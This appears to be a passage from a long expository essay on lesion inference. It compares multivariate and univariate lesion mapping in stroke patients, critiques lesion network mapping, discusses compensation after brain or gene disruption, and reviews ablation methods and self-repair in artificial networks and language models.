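MSA is also multivariate. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) compared it with lesion-symptom mapping in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*. They used the same 581 patients, took 41 Brodmann areas as the parts, and invented functions that each depended on one or two of these areas, called the *sources*. Some functions were all-or-nothing and treated a source as lost once its damage passed a threshold. Others were graded, so the score fell in proportion to the damage.

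In the table, accuracy is the percentage of regions that a method correctly classified as sources or non-sources. Misplaced credit is the percentage of the total contribution that a method assigned to non-sources.

| Invented function | Mapping: accuracy | MSA: accuracy | Mapping: misplaced credit | MSA: misplaced credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One source, all-or-nothing | 48% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
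| One source, graded | 46% | 95% | 87% | 7% |
| Two sources, graded synergy | 33% | 59% | 87% | 18% |
| Two sources, graded redundancy | 33% | 64% | 87% | 19% |
| Two sources, all-or-nothing redundancy | 47% | 93% | 86% | 12% |
| The same with 10% noise | 77% | 98% | 86% | 23% |
| The same with 50% noise | 74% | 97% | 86% | 53% |

MSA was more accurate in every row, but with only one source among 41 regions, a method that named no region would still score 98%. Accuracy therefore mostly reflects false alarms. In the first row, the standard mapping found the source every time, but it also wrongly implicated about 21 of the 40 other regions.

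Accuracy also doesn't measure how much credit an innocent region receives. In the test of graded synergy, MSA gave some credit to roughly half of the innocent regions, but together they received only 18% of the total credit. At 50% noise, by contrast, MSA's accuracy was 97%, yet more than half of the credit went to the wrong regions. Accuracy was this high partly because Zavaglia and colleagues ignored any region with a contribution below 0.001 in the noisy tests, which removed many false alarms from the count.

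Despite its name, the "graded redundancy" test used two sources that contributed independently, since the score was the average of their intactness. MSA misplaced about a fifth of the credit, which is worrying because independence is the easiest relation between two parts.

The perfect result in the first row came from an easy test. MSA's input table marked each region as damaged or intact using the same threshold that determined the invented score, so one of the 41 columns was an exact copy of the answer. In real patients, an investigator doesn't know the right threshold, or whether the function follows the borders of the chosen regions.

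Zavaglia and colleagues also trained MSA in two or three different ways for each kind of function and reported whichever gave the higher accuracy. Choosing this way requires knowing the true sources, so a clinical study can't do it. They gave the same advantage to the other multivariate method they tested, but the standard mapping had no comparable choice of training methods. The team includes Claus Hilgetag, who helped introduce MSA in 2004. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but a test by a group with no stake in the method would be more convincing.

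Other comparisons favour multivariate methods less. Zavaglia and colleagues themselves cite a 2021 study by Ivanova and colleagues, *An Empirical Comparison of Univariate Versus Multivariate Methods*, which tested five univariate and eight multivariate methods on synthetic and real data and found no clear advantage for the multivariate ones. They also cite a 2019 study in which a multivariate method misplaced functions along the blood vessels, as the standard mapping does. Differences in analysis settings may explain some of the disagreement. *Methodological choices strongly modulate the sensitivity and specificity of lesion-symptom mapping analyses*, a simulation study based on scans of 959 stroke survivors, starts from the observation that results can vary substantially with these settings.

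Sperber and Umarova (2024) argued in *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, a commentary published alongside the 2024 test, that invented functions with one or two sources favour any method that tends to select only a few regions. They showed this with *Lasso regression*, which sets the weights of most regions to zero. Using scans of 180 stroke patients, they repeated each analysis on 100 random samples of 120. When they invented a deficit that came from one region, Lasso found that region almost perfectly, but the regions it selected for the patients' real attention and visuoconstructive scores varied drastically from sample to sample.

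Sperber and Umarova's result shows that success on simple invented functions is poor evidence of success on real ones. They tested Lasso rather than MSA, so their result does not establish that MSA would be equally unstable. They suggest that Lasso's instability could come from too few patients, abilities that depend on many regions, or a list of parts that omits relevant white-matter connections.

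### Correcting for the size of the stroke

Large strokes damage more regions and usually leave patients worse off, so a region that large strokes often hit will look important regardless of its function. Many researchers try to correct for this by subtracting the part of each patient's score that the total volume of damage predicts, then mapping what remains.

Zavaglia and colleagues tried this in their one-source tests. Accuracy rose from 48% to 71% for all-or-nothing functions and from 46% to 62% for graded ones. Misplaced credit fell from 88% to 26% for the all-or-nothing functions, but only from 87% to 83% for the graded ones.

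The objection to correcting for lesion volume is that volume and location are related. Mah and colleagues point out that strokes involving the cortex tend to be larger than those confined to deeper tissue, so the correction underestimates the cortex's role.

The eight patients show both the benefit and the drawback of this correction. Suppose that B and each half of A have the same volume, so that patients 1 to 4 have two units of damage, patient 5 has one, and the others have none. The best-fitting straight line predicts scores of about 43 for two units, 74 for one and 104 for none. After the investigator subtracts these predictions, patients with damage to B do 7 points better than the rest, so damage to B no longer appears to lower scores. But the apparent effect of damage to the front half of A shrinks from 40 points to 4, because the strokes that damaged A were also the largest. With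 realistic noise, a study could easily miss a 4-point effect.

Published findings on correcting for lesion size are also mixed. Zavaglia and colleagues cite one study in which the correction increased the bias. Another study they cite found a bias without adequate correction, but no need for correction when the score was unrelated to lesion volume, and recommended deciding case by case. Sperber and Umarova, who disagree with Zavaglia and colleagues about much else, agree that correcting for size does not fix univariate mapping.

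### Combinations that never occur

Of the eight patients, only patient 5 provides evidence against blaming B. Without patient 5, the rules "the score is 40 if B is damaged" and "the score is 40 if either half of A is damaged" would fit the data equally well. A multivariate method that favours simple rules would then choose the first, because it involves one piece of tissue instead of two.

Even with patient 5, the data do not settle the Shapley values. Treat A as one part that counts as lesioned if either half is damaged. The shares of A and B must add up to 60, the difference between a score of 100 with both intact and 40 with both lesioned. Patient 5 shows that the score with only B lesioned is 100. But no patient has damage to A alone, and the shares depend on what such a patient would score:

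| Score with only A lesioned | Share of A | Share of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 70 | 45 | 15 |
| 100 | 30 | 30 |

In the last row, A and B are redundant. This fits the data from all eight patients, even though the example was designed so that B contributes nothing. If patient 5 were missing as well, B's share could be anything from 0 to 60.

If a predictor fills these gaps, the shares depend on its assumptions. Clinical studies leave most of the table empty. The 2016 study by Zavaglia and colleagues had 77 of the 256 patterns of damage it needed for the left half of the brain, and 72 of the 256 for the right. They also describe an earlier application of MSA that had 23 patients and covered 11 regions, which have 2,048 possible combinations.

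Mah and colleagues accept that multivariate methods cannot help if an irrelevant region happens to predict the deficit better than any more complex pattern does. They suggest using small lesions that don't overlap, which are rare, or collecting data from hundreds to thousands of patients. More patients help only if some of them have the missing combinations of damage, and such patients may be rare. Sperber and Umarova cite evidence that a few dozen underlying patterns almost completely describe stroke damage across more than 900,000 voxels. They compare the problem to an ordinary regression with a handful of closely correlated variables. Statisticians would not trust such a regression to identify causes, even if it included all the variables at once.

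### What MSA found in 272 stroke patients

*Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* (2025) applies MSA to a system whose anatomy is already well known. The team studied whether 272 patients could move their left arm and leg normally six months after a stroke. After each round of MSA, the team moved the regions with the smallest shares into the "rest of the brain" and repeated the calculation, until the rest of the brain no longer had a significant share.

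Three parts remained, all on the right side of the brain, which controls the left limbs. They were the corticospinal tract, which carries movement commands from the cortex to the spinal cord; the internal capsule, a band of white matter that the tract passes through; and a pathway that links the cortex to the cerebellum.

A neurologist would expect the first two. The system is familiar, so the result is a reasonable check on the method. But it can't show how well the method separates the two shares, because damage to the tract and damage to the capsule were strongly correlated. The pathway to the cerebellum was less expected. The team says it may have a real role in movement, but that correlated damage might also explain its share.

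The primary motor cortex is missing from the list, although it helps to control voluntary movement. One possible reason the team gives is that only 10 of the 272 patients had damage to the group of fibres and cortex that includes it. The team also suggests that patients may have recovered from such damage within six months, or that the clinical score may be too coarse to detect clumsy fingers.

The predictor classified 95% of the patients correctly, compared with 80% for a predictor trained on shuffled scores. But 80% is a low baseline, because only 30 patients had weakness on the left and calling every patient normal would have been right 89% of the time. The team warns that in practice MSA depends heavily on predictors, and that correlated damage can bias them.

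### Lesion network mapping

Strokes in different places can cause the same symptom. Researchers introduced *lesion network mapping* in 2015 to try to explain this by looking for a network to which all those places connect. For each patient, the investigator uses brain scans from about a thousand healthy people to map which other regions have activity that rises and falls with activity at the lesion's location. Combining these maps across patients gives a network for the symptom.

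van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, noticed that the networks for conditions as different as addiction, migraine and stuttering looked alike. They traced this to the arithmetic. The healthy scans yield one large table of correlations between regions, with a row for each region. The standard version of the method picks the rows where the lesions are and adds them up.

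Suppose the activity of a well-connected region H has a correlation of 0.6 with each of P, Q and R, which have correlations of only 0.1 with one another. One disorder follows damage to P or Q, and another follows damage to Q or R. Adding the rows for P and Q in the correlation matrix gives H a total of 1.2, as does adding the rows for Q and R. Each lesioned region has a total of 1.1, including its correlation of 1 with itself, so H ranks first for both disorders. As the lesions spread over more of the brain, the totals approach the sum of all the rows, which measures only how strongly each region correlates with the rest of a healthy brain.

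Real maps behaved much as this predicts. The team reanalysed 102 published networks and found a significant trace of those row sums in 78 of them. When they moved the lesions from a study of patients with a disrupted sense of agency to random places, the new map typically correlated with the original at 0.84. They had enough lesion data to compare 78 maps with random artificial lesions, and 70 of those maps did not differ significantly, even by a lenient standard.

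Several researchers who use the method have replied that they already knew about the overlap and control for it. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* quotes Aaron Boes, one of the method's developers, who recommends comparing patients with a well-matched group without the symptom and testing whether the maps predict symptoms in new patients. Askham (2026), in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox reanalysed their own data and concluded that their maps were specific to the condition. Martijn van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can solve a problem that comes from using a single table of connections. František Váša, a neuroscientist who has not used the method in his own work, takes a position between the two sides.

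The published numbers are consistent with that view. The average correlation among the 102 networks, ignoring sign, was 0.40, so the networks were very similar for unrelated conditions but far from identical. Predicting symptoms in patients whose data were not used to make the map would be a better test than comparing the maps with one another. Askham mentions a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict deficits after stroke.

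The answer matters to patients because at least seven clinical trials rely on the method, some of them to choose where to stimulate the brain. Even a map specific to one condition would not show which part of the network causes the symptom, or whether treatment should excite or inhibit that part, because the map is based on correlations. *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals* (Hirabayashi, 2026) points out this limit and proposes disturbing the candidate circuits in animals before testing them in patients.

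## Does it matter when the effect of a lesion is measured?

Tests done long after a stroke tend to understate what the damaged region did, because the brain has had time to adjust. In the study of arm and leg weakness, for example, doctors tested patients after six months. Earlier tests tend to exaggerate the region's role, because sudden damage can also disrupt intact regions that depended on steady input from it, and the effects of that disruption can be mistaken for the loss of the damaged region's own function.

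In animals, experimenters can choose the timing. They can destroy tissue and wait for the animal to recover, or they can silence the tissue temporarily. They can do the latter with a drug such as muscimol or with *optogenetics*, which makes neurons sensitive to light so that a flash turns them on or off.

### A skill that survives a lesion but not an injection

Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for a drop of water. The training took 10,000 to 15,000 trials, according to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), and each rat developed its own routine to fill the interval, such as scratching the wall. After the team destroyed the motor cortex on both sides of the brain, the rats performed the same routines on their first day back.

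Rats that lost their motor cortex before training never mastered the task, even after months of practice. This comparison involved 15 intact rats and 11 with lesions, according to slides by the head of the laboratory, Ölveczky (2015). Kawai and colleagues concluded that the motor cortex "tutors" deeper structures, which can then perform the skill without it. They had deliberately chosen a task that needs no dexterity. Ölveczky told the Harvard Gazette that many mammals, including humans, need the motor cortex for fine movements.

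The same laboratory then got the opposite result by silencing the motor cortex temporarily. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, and the rats' performance collapsed, although the drug reached far less tissue than the earlier lesions had destroyed. In five other rats, activating the motor cortex with light for only 50 milliseconds also disrupted the skill. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* recounts that Ölveczky accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area completely. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat pressed the lever as well as ever.

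So a small, temporary loss did more harm than a large, permanent one. Otchy and colleagues proposed that the deeper structures can work without the motor cortex but not while its signals are changing abruptly. Nobody had mapped those structures in rats, so the team tested the idea in zebra finches, whose song circuit is well known. HVC, a region thought to time the song, receives excitatory signals from a smaller region called Nif.

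Five birds with Nif destroyed on both sides sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. Five others received muscimol in Nif and typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults that have lost HVC. The same dose a fraction of a millimetre above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so leakage into HVC probably doesn't explain the abnormal songs.

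Any recovery would have happened during the two silent days after surgery. To observe it, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side in awake birds while recording from HVC. They destroyed more than 80% of it in four of eleven birds. In those four, HVC's resting activity dropped immediately and recovered over the following hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but the song returned to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during song returned to normal by the third. Across birds, the more of Nif they destroyed, the more HVC's activity changed (a correlation of −0.91).

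Neurons that lose some of their input can become easier to excite until they fire at their usual rate again, a process called *homeostatic regulation*. In a computer model of HVC whose neurons do this, removing the input from Nif made songs slower and more likely to stop early, and both effects then faded. The birds' songs changed in the same way. Otchy and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms might also explain the recovery. They call an input *instructive* if it supplies information that a behaviour needs, and *permissive* if it supplies no such information but the behaviour still fails when the input suddenly stops.

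*Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* offers a different explanation for conflicting results about the motor cortex. In that study, sudden silencing stopped animals from reaching for a food pellet, and the paper suggests that reaching for a precise place needs the cortex whereas timing a lever press does not. It notes that the one rat in Kawai and colleagues' experiment that aimed precisely at the lever did get worse after its lesion. This may explain why the pellet and lever experiments disagree, but it can't explain Otchy and colleagues' result, because they saw both outcomes in the same task and even in the same rat.

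However, sudden interference with Nif does not always disrupt the song. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, light aimed at Nif's nerve endings in HVC for 200 milliseconds left the songs of four birds essentially unchanged, even though the same kind of manipulation had altered HVC's firing in anaesthetised birds. The disturbance may have to be longer or more complete to affect the song.

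### Diaschisis, from von Monakow to brain scans

Neurologists named such remote disturbances long before anyone could record them. *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis* reports that Constantin von Monakow discussed the idea in 1897, first used the word "diaschisis" in 1902, and was still revising his theory in 1914. He held that after less severe injuries, the lost functions return as the diaschisis wears off, without the patient relearning anything.

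Scanners, which von Monakow did not have, can now show reduced blood flow or metabolism in tissue that is structurally intact. The most common form of diaschisis after a stroke is *crossed cerebellar diaschisis*, in which damage to one side of the cerebrum reduces activity in the opposite half of the cerebellum. *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* found that estimates of how often diaschisis occurs vary widely, partly because studies scan patients at different times and define reduced activity differently. *Diaschisis as Cerebello-Cortical Loop Dysfunction in Acute Ischemic Stroke* warns that the word covers several kinds of change, which researchers should not treat as interchangeable. For instance, low metabolism in the cerebellum doesn't by itself show that the patient's behaviour has suffered.

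Waiting for diaschisis to pass may not work either. *Mapping the Landscape of Diaschisis in Traumatic Brain Injury* includes reports of remote changes long after the injury, in one case five years later. A late test can therefore have both errors at once, with some regions still depressed and others already doing extra work.

### Compensation within a few hundred trials

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, saw the second error develop while the region was still silenced. They studied LIP, an area of parietal cortex whose neurons are active while a monkey weighs evidence about where to look. Two monkeys judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. All four answered by looking at a left or right target. The researchers silenced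 LIP in one hemisphere, using muscimol in three monkeys and a drug that acts on an engineered receptor in the fourth.

At first the monkeys chose the target on the opposite side from the silenced LIP too rarely. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they were right about 60% of the time when that target was correct and 80–100% of the time when the other was. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500. It also started out weaker in later sessions, which were at least three days apart, in all three monkeys that received muscimol. The fourth monkey's dose varied too much between sessions to tell whether its bias also started out weaker over time.

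Electrodes showed that LIP was still silent, so the drug had not worn off. At the end of the sessions, two of the monkeys chose between two equal pieces of fruit, one on each side, and still strongly preferred the one on the same side as the silenced LIP. They had compensated only in the task they had been practising.

Averaging over the whole session would underestimate LIP's role. Two earlier studies with muscimol had found little or no effect on such decisions. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that those studies silenced too little tissue, so nearby neurons could compensate. In one of their own sessions they injected less than half the usual volume and saw no effect. This result fits their explanation, but the session was the monkey's fourth, so earlier practice could also account for it.

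A system may compensate for even a brief lesion. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, recorded from mice as they prepared a movement and used light to silence much of the premotor cortex on one side. The activity specific to the planned movement quickly returned. It did not return when they silenced both sides, which suggests that the intact side normally restores the missing information. The recovery is too quick to be relearning, so it seems to rely on redundancy that existed before the lesion. Wang, Abe and colleagues (2025) have since tracked individual premotor neurons as mice learned, to investigate how the network becomes so robust.

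### Never needed, or needed and replaced?

A lesion's effect can fade for at least two reasons. Suppose a behaviour scores 100 normally and 0 if regions A and B are both lost. In the first system, B alone produces the behaviour, but losing A's input disrupts B until it rebalances. In the second system, A alone produces the behaviour, and B learns to replace A after it is lost. If an experimenter removes only A, the score in both systems falls to 0 and later returns to 100.

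| System | Time of test | Both intact | Only A intact | Only B intact | Share of A | Share of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B disturbed by the loss of A | At once | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B disturbed by the loss of A | After recovery | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B replaces A | At once | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B replaces A | After recovery | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

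In the first system, A gets half the credit for work that B does if the test is early. In the second, B gets half the credit for work that A did before the lesion if the test is late. An investigator using MSA therefore has to measure every coalition at the same stage of recovery. If some scores are measured just after a lesion and others long after, the shares describe neither the original system nor the recovered one.

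If the experimenter lets the animal recover from the loss of A and then silences B, the suspected substitute, performance drops to 0 in both systems, because both depend on B by then. The experimenter therefore also needs to silence B in an animal that never lost A. If performance fails there too, B was already necessary, and if it doesn't, B either took over later or was a spare all along.

*Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* reports using light to silence part of the cortex on one side of the brain on successive days. Eye movements towards the opposite side were severely impaired on the first day but recovered on later days, when more neurons in the other hemisphere responded during those movements. Silencing that hemisphere as well brought the impairment back. The other hemisphere was therefore necessary for the recovered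 movements, though this result alone doesn't show whether it was necessary before.

*Optogenetically stimulating intact rat corticospinal tract post-stroke restores motor control* compares rats that had a stroke with rats that did not. After a stroke on one side of the brain, nerve fibres from the other side grew new routes to the affected limb's side of the body, and many of the rats regained their grasp. Using light to silence the rerouted neurons made the recovered grasping worse. Shining the light on the same area in rats that had undergone sham surgery, without a stroke, did not affect grasping. This is good evidence that these neurons began to support grasping after the stroke.

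For the lever-pressing rats, the evidence favours the first explanation. Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022), in *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, separately silenced two inputs to the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps control movement. The input from the motor cortex was necessary for learning the skill, but silencing it afterwards made no difference. Silencing the input from the thalamus disrupted the learned routine and prevented the rats from relearning it. The thalamic route was therefore already necessary before any damage to the motor cortex. The motor cortex could still make a smaller contribution through some other route.

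Removing both regions without the comparison is less informative. According to *Methods matter*, permanent loss of either the frontal eye field (a cortical area that directs the gaze) or the superior colliculus impairs rapid eye movements only temporarily, but loss of both causes a lasting impairment. After the loss of one, the remaining region may have learned to replace it, or may have been able to produce the movements without it from the start.

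All these tests require a candidate region, and recordings can suggest one. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes scans of monkeys with LIP silenced on one side. When the monkeys still chose a target on the affected side, several areas in both hemispheres were more active than usual. Heimbuch, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Shared somatosensory–motor neural population dynamics track motor recovery after stroke*, recorded from a premotor area and a touch area in three macaques recovering from lesions of the primary motor cortex. The monkeys' grasp improved as coordinated activity emerged across the two areas, whereas changes within either area alone were unrelated to recovery. These are correlations in three animals, and better grasping could have produced the coordination. Silencing one of the areas would be a stronger test, although that too is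 a sudden lesion and could disturb connected regions.

### Why a mutation can do less harm than a knockdown

Geneticists have a similar problem. They can mutate a gene permanently or use a *knockdown*, which temporarily reduces how much of the gene's product the cell makes. In zebrafish they often do this with *morpholinos*, synthetic molecules that interfere with the RNA copied from the gene. Embryos with the knockdown often have defects that mutants lacking the same gene do not.

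One possible reason is that morpholinos are toxic or affect other genes. *Genotype to Phenotype* recounts how Andrea Rossi and colleagues tested this explanation in 2015 on *egfl7*, a gene involved in blood vessel growth. They found evidence for *genetic compensation*, a change in the activity of other genes that makes up for the lost one. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) notes that this occurred in the mutants but not in the knockdown fish. On this account, measuring the mutation's effect underestimates what the gene normally does, just as measuring a brain lesion's effect late can underestimate what the damaged region normally did.

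One way to separate toxicity from compensation is to give mutants the morpholino used for the knockdown. If the morpholino is harmful only because it is toxic, it should harm mutants as much as normal fish. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* used this test on another gene. Mutants developed normal blood vessels, while the knockdown stunted vessels in normal embryos. When mutants received the morpholino, certain arteries grew significantly longer than in treated fish with a working copy of the gene. At least some of the harm in normal fish therefore came from losing the gene's product, and the mutants had some protection against that loss.

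The comparison with brain lesions is limited, because time may not explain the difference. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* describes a mechanism in which cells destroy the faulty RNA message from a mutated gene, and this destruction activates related genes. A mutation that produces no message should therefore trigger no compensation by this route, however long the fish lives. The same review attributes many of the discrepancies to toxic or off-target effects, and reports that some mutants compensate only when older.

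A gene that could replace another does not necessarily do so. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* describes fish with a muscle disease caused by losing the gene *smyd1b*. Artificially increasing the activity of a related gene, *smyd1a*, cured the disease, but the mutants had not increased that activity on their own.

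## How should a part of an artificial network be switched off?

An artificial network needs no time to recover from a lesion, because the experimenter can remove a part for one calculation and restore it for the next. The difficulty is deciding what removal means. Each unit passes a number, its *activation*, to later units, which need some number to do their own calculations, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement.

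### Four replacement values

*Zero ablation* sets a unit's activation to 0. *Mean ablation* sets it to the unit's average over a reference set of inputs. *Resample ablation* sets it to the unit's activation on another input, picked at random. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, added *optimal ablation*, which uses the constant that harms performance least. To find it, they usually start from the mean and adjust it in small steps until the loss stops falling.

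Suppose a unit's activation x is always 5, and the next unit computes max(0, x − 4), which gives 1. Zeroing the first unit changes the output to 0. The other three methods replace the 5 with another 5, so the output stays at 1. Zeroing therefore makes the unit look necessary, while the other methods make it look useless. Both results are correct, because the next unit needs an input above 4 to produce a nonzero output, but the first unit carries no information about the network's input and a programmer could replace it with a constant.

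Suppose the unit's activation is 3 for half the inputs and 7 for the other half, so the output is 0 or 3. The error in the table is the average squared difference from the intact output.

| Method | Unit always at 5: replacement | Error | Unit at 3 or 7: replacement | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Resample | 5 | 0 | 3 or 7, at random | 4.5 |
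| Optimal | 5 | 0 | 5.5 | 2.25 |

All four methods destroy everything the second unit conveys about the input, yet the largest error is twice the smallest. Li and Janson explain such gaps by dividing the damage into *deletion*, the loss of information, and *spoofing*, the effect of false information the replacement introduces. For example, if the unit would output a 3 but resampling gives it a 7, the next unit responds as if to a different input. The expected error from a random replacement is the average of the errors from the constants it draws from, so it can't be lower than the error from the best constant. Li and Janson therefore count any error above that minimum as spoofing.

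That is reasonable if the question is how much information a part carries. But a constant can also be useful, as the 5 is in the first example, and optimal ablation gives the part no credit for it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) applies the same distinction to zeroing and mean ablation. Zeroing removes both a part's usual level and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. The paper treats a large effect from zeroing as evidence only that the network needs the part when the alternative is removing it completely.

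Mean ablation also removes different information depending on the reference set. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Zeroing gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts relied on the usual activation. One name appears twice in all sentences of this kind, so averaging over them would have preserved that clue. They therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names.

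A related method, *counterfactual ablation*, takes the replacement value from a matched input that differs only in the relevant respect, such as the same sentence with different names. This keeps the replacement consistent with the rest of the network. But someone has to devise a suitable match for each task, and Li and Janson point out that some tasks may have none.

### Damage that comes from the intervention

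A network learns to handle the activations that occur in normal operation. Suppose two units are always either both at 3 or both at 7, and a later unit computes their difference, which is always 0. Setting one of them to its mean of 5 makes the difference 2. Later layers have never received this value, so their response is unpredictable. The network is then *off-distribution*, and part of the measured damage comes from the intervention rather than the loss of the unit.

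The problem is worse in a Shapley analysis, because on average half of the other parts are missing when a part joins. Ghorbani and Zou replaced the output of each missing filter with its mean, and in each order their image network stayed broken until about 90% of the filters had joined. They gave a filter no credit when it joined before that point, so their shares mostly describe what filters do in a nearly intact network. The same doubt applies to the language model in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, whose accuracy on word problems fell to zero after it lost 40 experts.

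Resampling has another difficulty when many parts are removed. The replacement activations may not fit together if each comes from a different input. Taking them all from the same input avoids this, but a network with every part replaced then processes that other input, which changes the baseline. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that the floor of one of its accuracy scores was about 0.5 when removed parts were set to zero, but 0 when they were given activations from another input. The total to divide among the parts can therefore depend on how they are removed.

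Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, give an example of how badly the shares can go wrong. They studied a model's inputs, but the arithmetic is the same for its internal units. The output is (x − 2)(y − 3), with x = 3 and y = 4. Setting x to 2 or y to 3 makes the output zero, so these are the natural values for absence. The last column shows the result of using 1 for both instead.

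| Intact inputs | Output if absent means x = 2, y = 3 | Output if absent means x = 1, y = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 2 |
| x | 0 | −2 |
| y | 0 | −1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Share of x | 0.5 | −1 |
| Share of y | 0.5 | 0 |

Both pairs of shares satisfy the Shapley axioms, so the axioms can't detect the mistake.

No simple baseline is best in every case. Ren and colleagues measured how much of the original interaction among inputs survived removal, and how much new interaction the removal created. Means did much better than zeros on handwritten digits (0.30 against 1.17, where lower is better), but slightly worse on small colour photographs (0.80 against 0.66). Their own method scored 0.22 and 0.12 respectively, but it learns baselines for this goal, so the comparison favours it.

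### How far the methods disagree

Li and Janson removed parts of GPT-2 small one at a time and measured how much its performance fell on the task with Mary and John.

| Method | Optimal loss as a percentage of this method's loss, for the median part | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

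Optimal ablation must have the smallest loss of these four methods, so the finding is how much larger the other losses are. For the median part, zeroing did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation. Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing, although some of it could come from removing a constant that the network needs. The choice of method also changes how the parts rank, not only the scale of the measured losses.

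GPT-2 may be an unusually bad case for zeroing. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation in seven language models by correlating the performance drops they caused. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The two methods agreed closely in the five models because average activations there were almost exactly zero, so both methods inserted nearly the same number. In GPT-2 the averages were often well away from zero. Much of the early research on removing parts of language models used GPT-2, so warnings about zeroing from that research may be too strong for some newer models.

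Some conclusions hold whichever method is used. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) used counterfactual, mean and zero ablation to test whether a model with 32 billion parameters has separate neurons for different kinds of task. In one comparison using mean ablation, removing a domain's neurons lowered accuracy by 6.2 percentage points within that domain and 0.6 points on other tasks. A difference that large can still be clear when the individual measurements contain considerable error.

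Other conclusions depend more on how parts are switched off. *Matryoshka attribution* tested methods that use gradients to find a model's important parts. Some did well when the test replaced the remaining parts with activations from another input, but much less well when it zeroed them. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) observes that studies often don't state the replacement value, the performance measure or the reference set. Two studies of the same part can therefore get different results even if neither made an error.

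### Language models that repair themselves

Even a well-chosen replacement can have a misleadingly small effect, because later parts of a language model may make up for the missing one. This *self-repair* happens within a single pass from input to output and changes no connections, so it involves no learning, unlike some recoveries in animals.

Most language models are *transformers*. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which move information between words, and a block of neurons called an *MLP*. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*. The model converts the final total into a score, or *logit*, for each possible next word. A head's *direct effect* is the amount its own output adds to the correct word's logit. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3.

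Wang and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 small that copy "Mary" to the output. When they removed these heads, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. They called these *backup heads*. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the model preferred the correct name over the other name by 2.57 logits, and that removing the three main heads changed this preference by only 0.28. Removing the main heads together with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

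In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B, as it recalled facts. They removed whole attention layers by resampling. Often one later attention layer then contributed more to the leading word's logit, and later MLPs that normally lowered that logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

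Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair came from *dropout*, a training method that switches off units at random so that the network learns to work without them. Chinchilla 7B shows self-repair but was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, though it might still strengthen it. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on the name task increased self-repair for one of GPT-2 small's main heads, and suggests dropout as one possible reason, but doesn't test this.

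Both early studies used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models as they processed ordinary text. Self-repair was common in later layers but usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head.

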